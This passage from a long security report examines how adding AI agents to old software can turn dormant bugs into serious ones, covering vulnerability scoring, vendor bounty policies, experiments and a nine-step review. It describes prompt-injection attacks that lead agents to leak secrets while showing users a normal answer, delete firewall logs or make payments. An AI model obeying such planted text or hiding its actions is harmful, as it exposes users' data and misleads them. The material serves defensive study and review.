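Warnings, however, leave users to protect themselves. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* describes how text in an online guide could lead Antigravity to steal a developer's credentials, and criticises Google for relying on a disclaimer. According to CyberScoop, Pillar Security found a flaw that bypassed even Antigravity's cautious setting, Secure Mode, which Pillar researcher Dan Lisichkin called "the exact configuration a security-conscious user would rely on".

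The supplier that adds the agent probably has the strongest duty to deal with the flaw, even if it didn't cause it. The supplier changed the setting in which people had judged the old flaw, can usually examine both the agent and the existing software, and can delay the release. If it also owns the flawed code, it should repair that code too, because a single repair takes less work than guarding the flaw for years. Customers who connect the parts themselves take on much of the duty, although they can usually see less of the code than suppliers can.

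### Scoring a chain of flaws

CVSS rates one vulnerability at a time. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) allows an analyst to publish an extra score for a chain of vulnerabilities used in sequence. This score combines the ratings for the easiest exploitation with those for the worst harm.

In FIRST's example, one flaw gives full control of a computer to an attacker who already has an ordinary account on it. A second flaw lets an outsider run code on that computer with limited effect, but only after a user takes some action. The outsider can use the second flaw to get the local access that the first requires, so the two flaws chained together are scored as a remote attack that ends in full control.

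That reasoning holds only if one step supplies what the next one needs. An outsider who steers an agent may gain the local account that the invoice bug requires, but not control over the bug's timing. An analyst who took the easiest answer on every measure would score that combination too high.

The chained score appears beside the individual scores without replacing them, so an old flaw can keep its low public score after someone publishes a high one for the combination. The analyst also has to identify the vulnerabilities in the chain, which is awkward for prompt injection because a model's general tendency to follow hostile text usually has no CVE. FIRST lets analysts name a general type of flaw or describe a precondition instead of citing a CVE.

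A further rule limits the score to a "reasonable, final outcome" that the analyst is confident an attacker can achieve. FIRST gives the example of a web server that reveals its administrator's password. If the analyst knows of nowhere the attacker could use the password, the score covers only the leak. If the attacker already has an ordinary account on the machine and could log in again as the administrator, the score covers full control.

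By the same reasoning, whoever scored the help-desk flaw before the agent existed was right to ignore what an agent might do, but an analyst who knows about the agent should consider what it can do.

### Why old scores rarely change

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), the specification for version 4.0, defines the base score by characteristics that are "constant over time and across user environments". A supplier that accepts this definition has no obvious reason to revisit a flaw's score when other parts of the product change.

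The closest thing to a rule for such changes concerns libraries, which are code that many products share. An analyst who scores a flaw in an image-conversion library should assume that products will pass it images from strangers and run it with high privileges. Each product that uses the library then needs its own score, which is lower if the product opens only local files and 0 if it never uses the faulty function.

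Old help desk software with a new agent is in a similar position, since the same code now serves a different purpose. But FIRST's rule covers products that use a library, and it doesn't require a supplier to rescore old flaws in its software whenever it adds a feature.

A supplier could publish separate scores for the editions with and without the agent, because FIRST allows several base scores for one flaw if it scores differently in different versions of a product. If the supplier publishes only one score, FIRST requires the highest. The supplier couldn't easily ignore an agent that is off by default, because FIRST tells analysts to assume whatever configuration the attack requires.

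Customers who adjust a score for their own environment can raise it as well as lower it. FIRST gives the example of a function that normally requires administrator privileges. If a customer's system grants those privileges to everyone without a login, the customer can change the answer for required privileges to "none". However, FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* lets each organisation decide when to update its answers.

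Many organisations will probably never add this information. Mayuresh Dani of the security company Qualys told README's *CVSS 4.0 is shaking up vulnerability management. Here’s what’s changed* that those without the staff to do so would use the supplier's score. The supplier can then treat the score as permanent while the customer assumes it is up to date.

### One flaw scored twice

The table scores the help-desk flaw before and after the supplier adds the agent. The attack is equally difficult in both cases because the outsider still has to get past the filter and wait for someone to merge the queries.

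| Measure in version 4.0 | Without the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Attack route | Network | Network |
| Complexity | High | High |
| Other attack requirements | None | None |
| Privileges needed | None | None |
| User interaction | Active | Active |
| Loss of confidentiality | Low | High |
| Loss of integrity | Low | High |
| Loss of availability | None | None |
| Harm to other systems | None | None |
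| **Version 4.0 score** | **2.1** | **7.4** |
| **Version 3.1 score** | **4.2** | **6.8** |

Version 4.0 bases its scores on expert comparisons instead of a formula like the one that gave the invoice bug its 2.2. FIRST sorted about 15 million combinations of answers into 270 groups and asked experts which group in each pair was more severe. It ranked the groups with the method used to rank chess players, then spread them across the scale from 0 to 10. The calculator finds the group that matches the analyst's answers and makes a small adjustment within it. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, reports scores of 2.1 and 7.4 for the same two sets of answers in examples about other flaws.

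Under version 3.1, the exploitability part of the score is 1.62 in both columns, while the harm part rises from 2.51 to 5.18. The flaw stays in the medium band. Under version 4.0, it moves from low to high, so a company that promptly fixes everything rated high would promptly fix this flaw only if it used version 4.0.

The customer can rescore the flaw without waiting for the supplier by changing the two harm answers to "high" for its own environment. The calculator then gives the same 7.4, but that score applies only to that customer.

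These figures assume that the agent reliably follows an altered note. CVSS has no measure for a model that follows only one note in 50. The closest measure is "other attack requirements", which covers attacks that may need several attempts because of conditions outside the attacker's control. An analyst could reasonably mark it "present", which would lower the 7.4 score somewhat.

### When suppliers count prompt injection as a vulnerability

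Microsoft has had separate severity ratings for AI flaws since it published *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023). It currently rates prompt injection by its consequences. An injection that steals another user's data, or takes privileged actions on that user's behalf, is Critical if the user doesn't have to do anything and Important if they do. This may explain why Microsoft rated the Excel flaw Critical despite its score of 7.5.

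Microsoft's rules for Windows are more relevant to old flaws. If a flaw can combine with intended behaviour to cause a more serious type of harm, Microsoft rates the flaw at the more serious level. A similar rule for agents would cover the help-desk flaw, because the agent is supposed to follow staff notes.

Google's AI reward programme, announced in October 2025, excludes prompt injection as such, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. But in practice Google also considers the result, and it accepts some attacks that use prompt injection. Its examples include an injection that makes Google Home unlock a door and one that sends a summary of someone's email to the attacker, according to OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*.

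Google's handling of Antigravity shows how hard it is to draw the line. Google classed one researcher's report as intended behaviour, according to Willison. It listed data theft and code execution through the browser agent as known issues, which made new reports of them ineligible for a reward. Google (2023) already excluded known issues from its rewards, so it was not denying that these were flaws. Google did pay for the flaw in Secure Mode, and patched it on 28 February 2026, 53 days after Pillar Security reported it. Perhaps Google treated this flaw differently because it broke a specific protection that Secure Mode offered.

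Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguish security vulnerabilities from "abuse risks". A vulnerability is a loophole that requires a fix, whereas an abuse risk is often part of a useful feature, which Google may need to protect without switching it off. The template folder looks like an abuse risk and the help-desk flaw looks like a vulnerability, though an agent could make either dangerous.

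In March, OpenAI (2026) set up a separate reward programme for safety problems that may not qualify as security vulnerabilities. It accepts reports of third-party injections that lead an agent to take a harmful action or leak a user's sensitive information, if the attack works at least 50% of the time. The threshold presumably spares staff from investigating results they can't reproduce, but it also excludes an attack that works one time in ten, even though an attacker may be able to keep trying. OpenAI may move reports between this programme and its security programme, so it hasn't committed to classifying these flaws as either safety or security problems.

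With Claude Code, Anthropic places some of the responsibility on users. It responded to the IDEsaster findings with a warning and later made the agent ask before editing certain settings. This is only one product, so it doesn't establish a general rule.

All these policies cover reports of attacks, so they apply once a researcher has made an attack work. A maintainer with a ten-year-old ticket about garbled notes would have no reason to consult them.

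### OWASP's score for agents

OWASP's Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) tries to measure how much an agent worsens a flaw. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced the current draft in March. It starts with the CVSS score and adds an uplift:

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (F ÷ 10) × T

F is the sum of ten factors, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. They include how freely the agent acts, how powerful its tools are and whether it keeps a memory between sessions. T reflects whether attackers have a working method, and is normally 0.97. The analyst then reduces the total by up to a third if the product has effective protections.

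If the help-desk agent's factors add up to 6.5 and there are no such protections, the uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97, or about 5.0, which raises the flaw's score from 2.1 to 7.1. When the uplift is much larger than the original score, OWASP advises companies to restrict the agent instead of focusing on a patch, because the agent is the main source of risk.

This is sensible if similar flaws are likely to remain. But OWASP also states that patching without restricting the agent won't materially reduce the risk. That is an overstatement, because completely fixing the help-desk flaw would stop that attack, however powerful the agent was.

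The method can also count the agent twice. OWASP tells analysts to account for the systems a compromised agent could reach when they set the CVSS score, then adds points for the agent's tools. An analyst who started from the 7.4 in the table would end up with 9.0, which is rated critical.

AIVSS accepts only CVSS version 4.0 scores, which FIRST introduced in November 2023, so someone would have to rescore a ten-year-old flaw before using the method. A risky feature without a CVE would need a score from scratch. OWASP's ten worked examples all begin with an agent already in place, so none compares a product before and after it gained one. The method is still a draft, and OWASP describes the values it assigns to protections as provisional.

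### Whether every score would become high

If analysts assumed that an attacker controlled an agent behind every flaw, most scores might become high and stop being useful for setting priorities. OWASP's ten examples partly support this concern. CVSS rates three as critical, three as high, three as medium and one as low, while AIVSS rates seven as critical and three as high. With the help-desk agent's factors, AIVSS would give a score of 6.3 even to a flaw that CVSS rated 0.1.

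CVSS doesn't require that assumption. FIRST explains that a "reasonable" worst case is a plausible one, based on how people typically deploy the product, not the worst anyone can imagine. An agent should affect the score if it comes with the product and an attacker could use it together with the flaw. If the agent can't open staff notes, the help-desk flaw should stay at 2.1.

FIRST also tells analysts to count only what an attacker gains by exploiting the flaw. Someone who already controls an agent that can open every invoice gains nothing from a bug that leaks part of one, so the invoice bug would keep its low score in that product. The help-desk flaw deserves its 7.4 because it gives the outsider control of the agent.

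## How strong the evidence is

The published cases give uneven support to the claims that an agent can make a dormant bug serious, that this happens often, and that attackers take advantage of it. Each claim could be true even if the next one is false.

One good example is enough to show that adding an AI agent can change which old bugs can be exploited, and code editors provide one. IDEsaster used editor features that were "never designed with autonomous AI agents in mind", according to BeyondMachines' *Researchers report a vulnerability class in AI-powered development tools dubbed IDEsaster*. Several suppliers issued CVEs or changed their products in response.

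Those features are old, but they are not coding mistakes. There is still no fully documented case in which an agent made it possible to exploit a coding mistake that clearly predates the agent. Microsoft has not said how old the Excel flaw is, the ServiceNow faults came with the agent package, and exploiting the old Google keys did not require an agent.

### How common it is

Researchers usually publish only the attacks that work, because a failed attempt to mislead a payroll agent, for example, rarely gives them anything to present at a conference. Nobody knows how many attempts have failed, so half a dozen published cases could be the result of testing ten products or a thousand.

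Noma, AppOmni and Truffle Security also sell or promote security products, which probably affects what they examine and how alarming their reports sound.

Marzouk's IDEsaster study comes closest to measuring how common these vulnerabilities are. Every product he tested was vulnerable, but they were all coding tools, many of them based on the same editor, so the result can't be extended to accounting or help desk software.

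CVE records don't give a rate either. They have a category for software that fails to make text safe before passing it to a language model, but GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists only 19 records in it. The newest, from October 2026, concerns a flaw in GitLab, a software development platform, that could have let one user plant instructions for an AI agent. The Excel, ServiceNow and EchoLeak records are in other categories, so a count based on this one would miss them. Searching for "AI" instead would bring in ordinary flaws in AI products.

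### What controlled tests have measured

In *Silent Egress* (February 2026), Lan and colleagues at eBay measured how often an agent leaked a secret after reading a hostile web page. The agent used Qwen2.5 7B, a small model they ran on their own equipment. The user always asked for a summary of the page, which contained instructions to send the secret to an outside server.

The researchers tried 16 versions of the attack 30 times each, and the agent leaked data in 423 of the 480 runs (88%). Simple versions worked in 238 of 240 runs and more complicated ones in 185 of 240. In 120 runs with harmless pages, the agent never sent anything to the attacker's server, which is good evidence that the hostile text caused the leaks. In 95% of the successful attacks, the answer shown to the user looked normal.

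Lan and colleagues made the attack easier by putting the secret directly into the model's input, giving the model few standing instructions and telling it exactly how to use its tools. But they did not disguise the hostile text, which is why they call their success rates a lower bound. Given both effects, 88% is neither a minimum nor a maximum for a commercial product.

They then tested defences on one version of the attack, with 30 runs for each. Telling the model to ignore instructions in web pages cut the leak rate from 100% to 67%. Marking the page as untrusted made no difference. With an allowlist of permitted addresses, the model still tried to send the secret in every run but never succeeded. This is the best experimental support for the idea that exploitability depends on the setting, because the model and the page stayed the same and only the reachable addresses changed. However,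 the attacker's address in this test was not on the list, whereas EchoLeak got past an allowlist by using an approved service.

#### Newer models

Lan and colleagues suggest that more capable models could be easier to attack because they follow instructions better. In Mellafe Zuvic's tests from June 2026, however, the flagship models attempted far fewer unauthorised actions than the cheaper ones. Even among Google's models, a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro attempted none of these actions, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted 98%.

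The wording of the attack matters as well. Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, never attempted the unauthorised action when the injection was crude, but did so 57% of the time when the request was disguised as part of the user's task. For Mistral Large, the rate rose from 3% to 46%. A low failure rate against crude attacks is therefore very weak evidence that a supplier's agent can resist disguised ones.

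Anthropic's 0.41% figure for adaptive attacks is more informative because those attacks changed in response to the defence, but it covers only coding tasks. Google doesn't expect a final fix for indirect prompt injection. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes that it is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on" from.

#### Changing the safeguards but not the agent

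*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) compares a three-agent system with and without an independent authorization check. One agent gathered information, a second reviewed the proposed action and a third carried it out. The agents used Gemma 4 31B on 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe, and the researchers repeated the experiment three times.

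A forged approval inside a document never led to an unsafe action, even without the check, but it led the reviewing agent to block 59% of the legitimate tasks. In the other attack, every unsafe action went ahead without the check and none did with it. The 100% rate without the check was built into the design, because the researchers had replaced the reviewer with a program that always approved. The result is evidence of how well the check contains a compromised agent, but it doesn't measure how often an attacker can compromise one.

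### The missing comparison

No published study seems to compare the same product with and without an agent. Lan and colleagues removed the hostile text and Safin and colleagues removed the safeguards, but both kept the agent throughout. Neither tested an old product with a backlog of known flaws.

A useful comparison would start with a random sample of minor flaws and risky features from one product's backlog, because picking the promising ones would recreate the selection problem. Testers would give the same attackers the same amount of time with the agent off and then on, using an isolated copy of the product and invented data. For each flaw, they would record whether an outsider could cause harm, what access the outsider needed, how many attempts it took and how much damage followed. They would have to repeat every test because an agent may behave differently each time.

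Researchers would also need to test a version of the product in which the agent is replaced by a conventional feature that has the same permissions but follows fixed steps. If old flaws became just as serious in that version, the cause would be the new permissions, not the agent's freedom to choose its actions.

The sample would not have to be huge. If none of 100 randomly chosen flaws became serious, the testers could be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of all the flaws in that product would. A backlog of 2,000 flaws could still include up to about 60 serious ones.

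### Whether attackers use it

CISA's *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog* lists flaws that attackers are known to have used, and CISA describes it as the authoritative source on the subject. The table combines this list with reports from the suppliers and researchers.

| Case | Public evidence of real attacks |
|---|---|
| Excel | None known at disclosure in March 2026, and no CISA listing by late October |
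| ServiceNow | None known at disclosure in January 2026, and no CISA listing by early November |
| EchoLeak | None known at disclosure in June 2025, and no CISA listing by mid-November 2026 |
| ForcedLeak | No reported attack, though Salesforce has not publicly ruled one out |
| Code editors | Researchers' demonstrations, with many CVEs that CISA would have to list separately |
| Google keys | Large bills from stolen keys, but no proof that the thieves used old public ones |

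CISA also recorded "none" for exploitation in the CVE records of the first three cases, but it did so within three days of each disclosure and has not updated those entries since. GCVE's *CVE-2026-26144* (2026), for example, dates the Excel entry to 11 March. The CISA list leaves out ForcedLeak because it includes only flaws with a CVE. The list is also meant for flaws that organisations can act on, and Microsoft repaired EchoLeak on its own servers, so CISA would have had little reason to list it.

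GCVE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026) includes a statistical model's forecast from November 2026 of a 53% chance of attacks on the ServiceNow flaw. This is an estimate, not a record of observed attacks. According to GCVE, the same model's estimate for EchoLeak was 7%, about 18 months after Microsoft had fixed that flaw for all users.

The lack of known attacks is weak evidence that attackers aren't interested. Of all CVEs with 2025 identifiers, 26% had public exploit code or details by the end of the year, but attackers had used only about 1% (VulnCheck, 2026). Even if every exploited flaw was among those with public details, attackers used only about 4% of that group. At that rate, the chance that attackers would use none of three such flaws is 89%. Critical flaws probably attract more attention than average, which would make that chance somewhat lower.

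ServiceNow disclosed CVE-2026-6875, a conventional flaw, on 13 July 2026, and by 20 July the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security was citing reports of exploitation, according to the security company Penligent. ServiceNow said it had seen no evidence linking the activity to systems it hosted. Attackers clearly watch ServiceNow's disclosures, and defenders can notice attacks within a week. Defenders would have found it harder to notice someone using BodySnatcher, because the attacker would have looked like an ordinary employee.

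Attackers also exploit conventional flaws in AI products. *CISA Adds One Known Exploited Vulnerability to Catalog* (TheNote) reports that CISA listed an SQL injection flaw in LiteLLM, software that connects applications to language models. In August 2026, CISA listed two flaws that *CISA Adds Linux Kernel + JFrog Artifactory CVEs to KEV* (Hayes, 2026) links to exploitation by an OpenAI agent, but that agent carried out the attack rather than giving an attacker access.

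#### Prompt injection outside the laboratory

People try to steer other people's agents. In April 2026, Google reported searching the Common Crawl web archive for known injection patterns. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* says that the archive adds two to three billion pages a month, and that Google searched sites such as blogs and forums but not social media. Gemini and human reviewers removed the false alarms.

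Most of what remained was pranks, experiments, search-engine tricks and attempts to keep agents away, but a few were malicious attacks. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* reports that some pages told agents to delete all the files on the user's computer, which Google thought unlikely to work.

Google's search could find only public pages with familiar wording. A search like it would have missed the text in EchoLeak, which arrived by email, and the text in ForcedLeak, which came through a customer form.

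Other reports describe more determined attempts. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, documented 22 techniques in March 2026, including one meant to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer, according to VPN Central's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical*. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites designed to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments. By August, criminals were developing tools for such attacks, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026).

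Alibaba Cloud, an established company, also sent prompts asking AI agents for local data and their operating instructions, as an anti-abuse measure. It has said it will stop, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026).

All this is evidence that attackers have the motive and some of the skill to mislead agents. To exploit a dormant bug, they would also have to know that it exists and that the agent can reach it. None of the public evidence on the main cases shows an attacker doing that.

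### Other explanations for the run of cases

More researchers are now examining agents, which would produce more reports even if the products were no worse. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026, four teams broke agents in four different ways within ten days. The increase in research could easily explain why these cases came so close together, but it doesn't explain why a flaw becomes more harmful when an agent is present.

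AI-assisted bug finding has increased reports of every kind. TrendAI ZDI counted 84 new Microsoft CVEs in the March 2026 release and called that fairly typical for the month. By mid-November, GCVE counted 4,921 Microsoft records over 180 days, or about 820 a month. The two counts don't cover exactly the same things, but the increase is too large for that to matter much. Reports of flaws involving agents would have risen in this period even if their share of the total had stayed the same.

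However, this is a poor explanation for the main cases, because researchers reported EchoLeak, ForcedLeak, IDEsaster, BodySnatcher and the Google keys in 2025, before most of the increase. Only the Excel flaw is from 2026, and its finder is anonymous.

A better rival explanation is that the exploited bugs are new. A supplier that adds an agent also adds tools, settings and connections, often in a hurry, and new code has bugs. This explains most of BodySnatcher and the allowlist in EchoLeak, but not the editors' project settings or the Google key that had been on a public page since at least February 2023. Suppliers could settle many of the doubtful cases by stating in their advisories when the flawed part first appeared.

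### Ordinary bugs with an AI label

A sceptic could say that nothing in these cases is new. Microsoft classified the Excel flaw as cross-site scripting, and ServiceNow classified BodySnatcher as unnecessary privileges. Both kinds of flaw are far older than language models. The fixes, such as replacing a shared secret or removing an address from a list, were also familiar. Security companies have good reason to put "AI" in a report's title because it attracts headlines and customers.

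A bug's category describes the programmer's mistake, which is useful for deciding how to fix it, but it doesn't cover who can reach the bug or what they can do next. Unit 42 warns that the effect of a hidden prompt depends on the privileges of the system that reads it, so the same text could be a nuisance in one product and do serious damage in another. The effect of an ordinary bug also depends on the privileges of the software that contains it.

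The sceptic's claim that "AI" is only a label holds for Google's keys, which were dangerous without an agent. It doesn't hold for the code editors, where an attacker without the agent would again have to persuade a developer to trust a malicious project. By AppOmni's account, it doesn't hold for ServiceNow either, because without the agent an impostor could do little more than phish.

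## What a security review should require before an agent is added

A reviewer who looks only at a new agent will miss a weak identity check or a risky editor feature that existed before the agent was added. Government agencies and a European standards body have published advice on securing agents, and some of it covers the older software around them.

### What six government agencies advise

On 1 May 2026, six security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US jointly published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026; CISA, 2026). The guidance sorts the risks of AI agents into five categories and gives a hypothetical example of each.

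| Risk category | What it covers | The agencies' example |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs, or an attacker takes over its identity | A procurement agent can change contracts and approve payments |
| Design and configuration | Permission checks are out of date, or systems are poorly separated | A support agent keeps relying on permissions it received at start-up |
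| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in a harmful way or obeys a harmful request | An update agent deletes firewall logs because a user asked it to |
| Structural | Faults spread between connected agents and tools | Overloaded agents accept each other's errors, and one picks a malicious tool |
| Accountability | Nobody can work out why the agents acted as they did | Several agents contribute to a wrong payment, and their logs are fragmented |

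The agencies use the procurement example to explain the confused deputy. An organisation gives an agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only at launch. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, which lets them change contracts and approve payments. These actions appear in the logs as those of a trusted agent, which delays detection. Someone had presumably judged the tool low-risk because it could do little by itself, as maintainers do with dormant bugs.

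The firewall example fits the formal definition of a confused deputy more closely. The person who asks for the deletion is outside the privileged IT group, but the agent has permission to delete the logs and does so.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access. An agent should have the least privilege its task requires, and should get temporary credentials for high-impact actions. Systems should check the agent's permissions at every request, and the agent should not be able to change them. The agencies also say organisations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks".

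Taken literally, that last recommendation would rule out both an agent for the accounting program and Copilot reading an employee's email. But the same guidance explains when a person should approve system resets and the deletion of critical records, and an agent limited to low-risk tasks would never attempt either. The agencies evidently expect some organisations to give agents riskier tasks. The low-risk limit makes most sense as the default for an agent that nobody has reviewed.

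They also warn that an agent can significantly change the threats to an existing system. The hazards they mention include outdated allowlists and long-lived secrets, and these contributed to ForcedLeak and BodySnatcher. But they don't tell reviewers to reopen old bug reports.

### The NCSC's steps and the ETSI specification

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), one of the six agencies, had already published four steps by David C for reducing the risk of prompt injection. The first is awareness. Developers and the people responsible for the risk need to understand the problem, because they can't buy a product that removes it. The second is secure design, which relies on fixed safeguards outside the model to limit what it can do.

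His third step is to make injection harder, for example by marking outside text as data. He warns against filters that look for known phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly, and against any product whose makers claim it can "stop" injection. The last step is monitoring. An attacker will probably need several attempts, so a run of failed tool calls may be an early sign of an attack.

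David C fears a repeat of what happened with SQL injection. Websites came to depend on databases before most developers had learned to protect those databases, and about a decade of breaches followed. Companies are now adding language models to most kinds of software in much the same way.

He matched his steps to TS 104 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, a specification from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI, 2025). It has 13 principles, divided into 72 items that an organisation can track. Several of its provisions would help with old software. Organisations must keep an inventory of their assets and the connections between them. They may give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems, and must assess the risk of each permission. They must also reconsider the threats whenever someone adds or changes a setting.

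Another ETSI provision could help customers who can't see a supplier's bug tracker. Developers who find an AI security threat they can't resolve must tell the organisations that run the system, which must then tell its users. An old flaw that a new agent can reach arguably counts as such a threat, but ETSI does not mention old flaws specifically, so a supplier could read the provision more narrowly.

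### Which of these are binding

The agencies' guidance and the NCSC's steps are advice. Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the joint guidance isn't legally binding but may influence what regulators expect.

ETSI's wording sounds stricter because many provisions use "shall", but they bind only organisations that choose to follow the specification or have agreed to do so in a contract. In December 2025, ETSI turned the specification into a European Standard, EN 304 223, with much the same provisions. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw conflicting standards, but that deadline did not apply to software companies. The Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no directive or regulation connected with the standard.

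The EU's AI Act is binding law. Article 14, as Surapani and colleagues describe it, requires that people be able to oversee, intervene in and interrupt a high-risk AI system. The Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet, and an agent that chases late invoices would probably fall outside them anyway.

Recommendations from the researchers who found the flaws are only advice unless a supplier builds them into its product. Google has partly done this by making Gemini reject unrestricted keys, whether or not their owners have read Truffle Security's report.

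### What the discoverers recommend

Under the "Secure for AI" principle that Marzouk described to The Hacker News (2025), a supplier that builds an agent into an old editor should include the editor in its threat model.

AppOmni warns that requiring a second proof of identity for account linking takes more than changing a setting, because the code behind it has to carry out the check. It also wants companies to approve each agent before use and to switch off unused agents, which can still be dangerous, as BodySnatcher showed. ServiceNow can flag agents that have been idle for more than 90 days.

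For Google's keys, Leon advises customers to find every project where Gemini is switched on, list the keys that can access it and check whether any are public. They should start with the oldest keys, because developers are most likely to have published those when Google still said doing so was safe. Truffle Security repeated the advice after Google's June fix and urged customers to move to the new type of key without waiting for the September deadline.

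Each discoverer's advice focuses on the kind of flaw they found. AppOmni's covers how a chatbot identifies employees and Truffle Security's covers searching web pages for old keys, so a company that followed only one would skip the other check.

### A review in nine steps

The following review combines this advice with the lessons of the public cases.

1. List what the agent reads and who can write it.
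2. List its tools, the identities involved and the destinations it can reach.
3. Reopen low-rated and unfixed flaws.
4. List old features that the agent's actions can trigger.
5. Audit old keys, allowlists and default settings.
6. Remove at least one dangerous combination of permissions.
7. Require approval for consequential actions.
8. Log the agent's actions and provide an off switch.
9. Repeat the review when someone adds a tool.

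The two lists come first because they show which old flaws, features and keys matter. Removing permissions comes before approval because it still works when the approver is tired or in a hurry.

#### What goes in and what comes out

The reviewer should list every source the agent reads, including its own memory, and record who can actually write to each one, which may differ from who is supposed to. For example, outsiders can alter the accounting program's staff notes through the help-desk flaw, even though the notes look like an internal source. The reviewer may therefore have to correct the list after re-examining the old flaws.

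For each tool, the reviewer should record whose permissions it uses, what it can change and where it can send data. The list of destinations has to include anywhere that the program displaying the agent's answers, such as the browser in EchoLeak, can send requests.

The reviewer also needs to know how the product identifies the person giving the agent instructions. TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation* quotes ServiceNow's advisory as saying that an impostor could "perform the operations that the impersonated user is entitled to perform". The identity check should therefore be strong enough to protect the most powerful account it gives access to.

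#### What the old software adds

A low severity rating usually depends on a barrier, such as the attacker needing an account on the computer. The reviewer should identify that barrier and check whether the agent removes it. If the flaw can stay unfixed, the reviewer should record in the ticket the condition that keeps it safe, such as "harmless while only staff can write notes", so that the next reviewer can check that condition instead of repeating the analysis. Published scores rarely change, so a company may also have to rescore the flaw for its own setup.

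Customers can reassess only the flaws they know about, so they should ask the supplier whether it reassessed its own unfixed flaws before releasing the agent and what it decided. A supplier may reasonably refuse to list unpatched flaws, but it should be able to describe how it checked them.

Risky features usually have no bug ticket, so a review of old tickets would miss them. A 15-year-old product may have thousands of features, so it is quicker to start with what the agent can change and trace what those changes trigger. In an isolated copy of the accounting program, a tester could save a harmless template and watch what else the program does. The tester would see the script run, even if nobody on the current team remembered that templates could contain one.

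The reviewer should find out what each old key now gives access to and where copies of it might be. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend replacing long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when a job is finished. The reviewer should also check who owns each address on an allowlist and whether it will forward requests to other addresses. Default settings should be checked too, especially auto-approval and any example agents that come enabled.

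#### Removing a dangerous combination

Once the reviewer knows which routes lead from a stranger's text to something harmful, a simple goal is to follow Meta's Rule of Two and remove one of the agent's three risky abilities, usually the one users would miss least. For example, an accounting agent that drafts replies for the bookkeeper to send is nearly as useful as one that sends them itself. This removes the risky ability only if the agent can't make other changes and its drafts don't load outside images.

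Something outside the model has to enforce the limit. *Delegation Without Trust* proposes a strict test: even an agent fully controlled by an attacker must be unable to exceed the authority it was given for the task. The study examined four widely used frameworks. Three had no built-in way to meet this test, and the fourth had only a partial one. The researchers work for a company that sells such controls, but the result is a good reason to ask which part of a product enforces the agent's limits.

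#### Asking for approval

Some tasks need all three abilities, and some actions are harmful even without them. Surapani and colleagues suggest letting an agent perform low-risk reads if its permissions are narrow and the reads are logged. They would require a person's approval for payments, deletions, permission changes, messages to outsiders and software releases.

They think a request that only says "allow this action" is of little use, because it doesn't show the person what authority is being lent. The request should show the exact action, the data involved and the sources that influenced the action. For example, if the accounting agent proposes new bank details for a supplier, the bookkeeper should see that the proposal came from an email that arrived this morning.

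In another example, a user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains text asking for the user's salary details. A check outside the model blocks the request because the task didn't include reading payroll data, so the user doesn't have to spot the attack. The user sees what happened only after the block, and then decides whether to allow the request.

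Approval requests also have to reach the right person. In BodySnatcher, the impostor could confirm the agent's actions without seeing its questions. A request to create an administrator should go to someone whose identity the product has verified separately, not back into the same conversation. The joint guidance adds that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

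#### Logs and the off switch

Reviewers should assume that some attacks will get past the earlier steps. David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including every model input, output and tool call. As the procurement example shows, the log also needs to record where each instruction came from. An entry showing only that the agent approved a payment looks normal even when a stranger's email prompted the approval. The agent must not be able to edit the log.

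The off switch should stop a task that is already running and cancel the agent's credentials. Hiding the agent from a menu is not enough, as ServiceNow's undeployed but active agents showed. Someone should test the switch before launch and confirm that the rest of the product works without the agent, because staff may otherwise hesitate to use the switch during working hours. ETSI also recommends that companies be able to restore a known good state, which matters if the agent has been changing records for a week.

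#### Repeating the review

The organisation in the procurement example reviewed its agent's permissions only once. A new tool, a new data source or a different model can each make the conclusions of an earlier review wrong. ETSI requires a new threat review when a setting changes, and recommends treating a major update as a new version that needs new tests.

The second review should take less time than the first. A fifth outbound channel would raise the number of possible routes for stealing data from the accounting program from 120 to 150. If the old results were still valid, the reviewer would need to examine only the 30 new routes. The reviewer would also have to check any old flaws or features that the new channel exposed.

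A product could enforce the second review by keeping a new tool inactive until someone has recorded the result. A written policy is easier to forget, especially when the person connecting the tool is not a programmer.

### Checking the steps against the cases

The table shows which steps should have caught each public case and what the reviewer would have had to notice.

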